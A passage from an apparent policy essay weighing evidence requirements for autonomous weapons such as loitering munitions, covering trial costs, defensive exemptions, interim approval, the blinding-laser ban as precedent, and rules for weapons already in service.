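This equals 100 when *q* is about 0.11, so waiting would save lives if the chance that the munition was bad were above 11%. This assumes that soldiers' and civilians' lives count equally and that trials would reliably reject a bad munition. The figure would rise to about 19% if the army would notice and withdraw a bad munition after ten months, so deploying early is less dangerous for an army that finds its mistakes quickly.

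The army could also run a shorter set of trials first. A munition that made one wrong attack in 20 would have almost no chance of completing 299 trials without one. At ten flights a day, 299 trials in each of the two desert conditions would take two months, and the delay would lead to ten deaths instead of 100. These trials would expose most very bad munitions, but a munition that made one wrong attack in 500 would still have about a 30% chance of passing. The trials might also not include a rare decoy that caused a wrong attack every time.

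These numbers are invented, and the answer would change if the munition saved 50 soldiers a month. An army facing defeat might reasonably accept much weaker evidence than one fighting a distant war by choice. But even an army facing defeat would rarely have a good reason to deploy the weapon with no evidence at all, because the first few weeks of testing are the most informative.

### Exemptions and provisional approval

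Supporters of the evidence requirement can exempt some defensive weapons from long trials. The best candidates are weapons that fire only at rockets, missiles and drones near the place they protect. Exempting weapons that fire at crewed aircraft would be more dangerous, as the Patriot shoot-downs showed. If the exemption covered every defensive weapon, a state might claim it for almost anything, since armies also attack tanks to defend themselves. Even an exempt weapon would need tests of whether it recognises airliners and whether its crew can switch it off.

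For offensive weapons, a state under pressure could grant interim approval, as Spayne and colleagues propose, once the munition had passed short trials for use in empty desert. Soldiers would get some of the benefit early, but only if the enemy's tanks were in the desert. The approval should expire on a fixed date, because a commander who finds the munition useful is unlikely to ask for the approval to be withdrawn.

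Waiting can also help the army that waits. A munition that attacks decoys wastes money and reveals its weaknesses to the enemy, and one that mistakes friendly vehicles for the enemy's can kill the soldiers it was meant to protect. The Slovenian article *Potrjeno* (2026) reports that representatives of Ukraine's defence industry and defence ministry said Ukraine prohibits AI from making the final decision to attack a human target. One reason they gave was that human operators greatly reduce the risk of hitting their own side. It isn't clear whether the prohibition existed at the time of the Terminator test, and HuffPost Greece reports that officials are discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rules. But Ukraine has more reason to hurry than almost any other country, and its officials still saw a military advantage in keeping a person involved.

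### The ban on blinding lasers

States have prohibited a weapon before using it in war. In October 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale, but no army was known to have used one in battle. The members agreed to the protocol under the same consensus rule that governs the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons, despite commercial and military interest in the lasers.

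Autonomous weapons are harder to ban in this way than blinding lasers. The laser protocol covers weapons with one specific purpose, which officials can usually recognise from the design, and armies could give them up while keeping lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Engineers can add autonomy to many weapons through software, and some armies already depend on it. The laser ban also required no evidence about human control, since a laser designed to blind people is prohibited however carefully a soldier aims it.

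The comparison works better for particular kinds of autonomous weapon. States could prohibit the ones that use sensor data to hunt people, before armies adopt them widely, and regulate the rest. The protocol on lasers similarly bans some laser weapons and requires states to take feasible precautions against blinding people with lasers that remain legal. After the November 2026 conference in Geneva, its president said the next two years of talks would clarify which autonomous weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak.

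### Rules for weapons already in service

Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert talks, warned in March 2026 that states risked being "overtaken by technological developments" if they waited to agree on rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). In a joint statement with two other groups in November, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt new rules before autonomous weapons became entrenched in military practice. Critics of the evidence requirement warn instead about delaying the weapons. Their case would be stronger if states were slow to agree on the rule during a fast arms race, because more armies would already have the weapons by the time it was adopted.

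A rule could still affect weapons in service if it applied to every new version. Loitering munitions destroy themselves when they attack, so an army with 6,000 of them that used 1,000 a month would need replacements within six months. If the replacements had new software or recognised new targets, the army would need new evidence before issuing them. The rule would take much longer to reach a ship's defence system that stays in service for 40 years, unless it also applied to upgrades.

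For older weapons, the state could set a deadline for a review, which could draw on a record of real use that new weapons lack. The Phalanx's crews have decades of experience with false alarms and mistaken targets. That experience would help only if the navy had written down the mistakes, including attacks that someone stopped in time. If the record was poor, the state could restrict the weapon until trials filled the gaps. It could, for example, allow automatic fire only when no friendly aircraft was nearby.

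Members of the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. But Le Poidevin mentions that European countries have recently withdrawn from it because of threats from Russia. A frightened government may likewise abandon a rule on autonomous weapons if it believes the rule is getting its soldiers killed. A requirement for evidence may then be easier to keep than a ban, because a state that wants the weapon can try to pass the tests instead of leaving the agreement.
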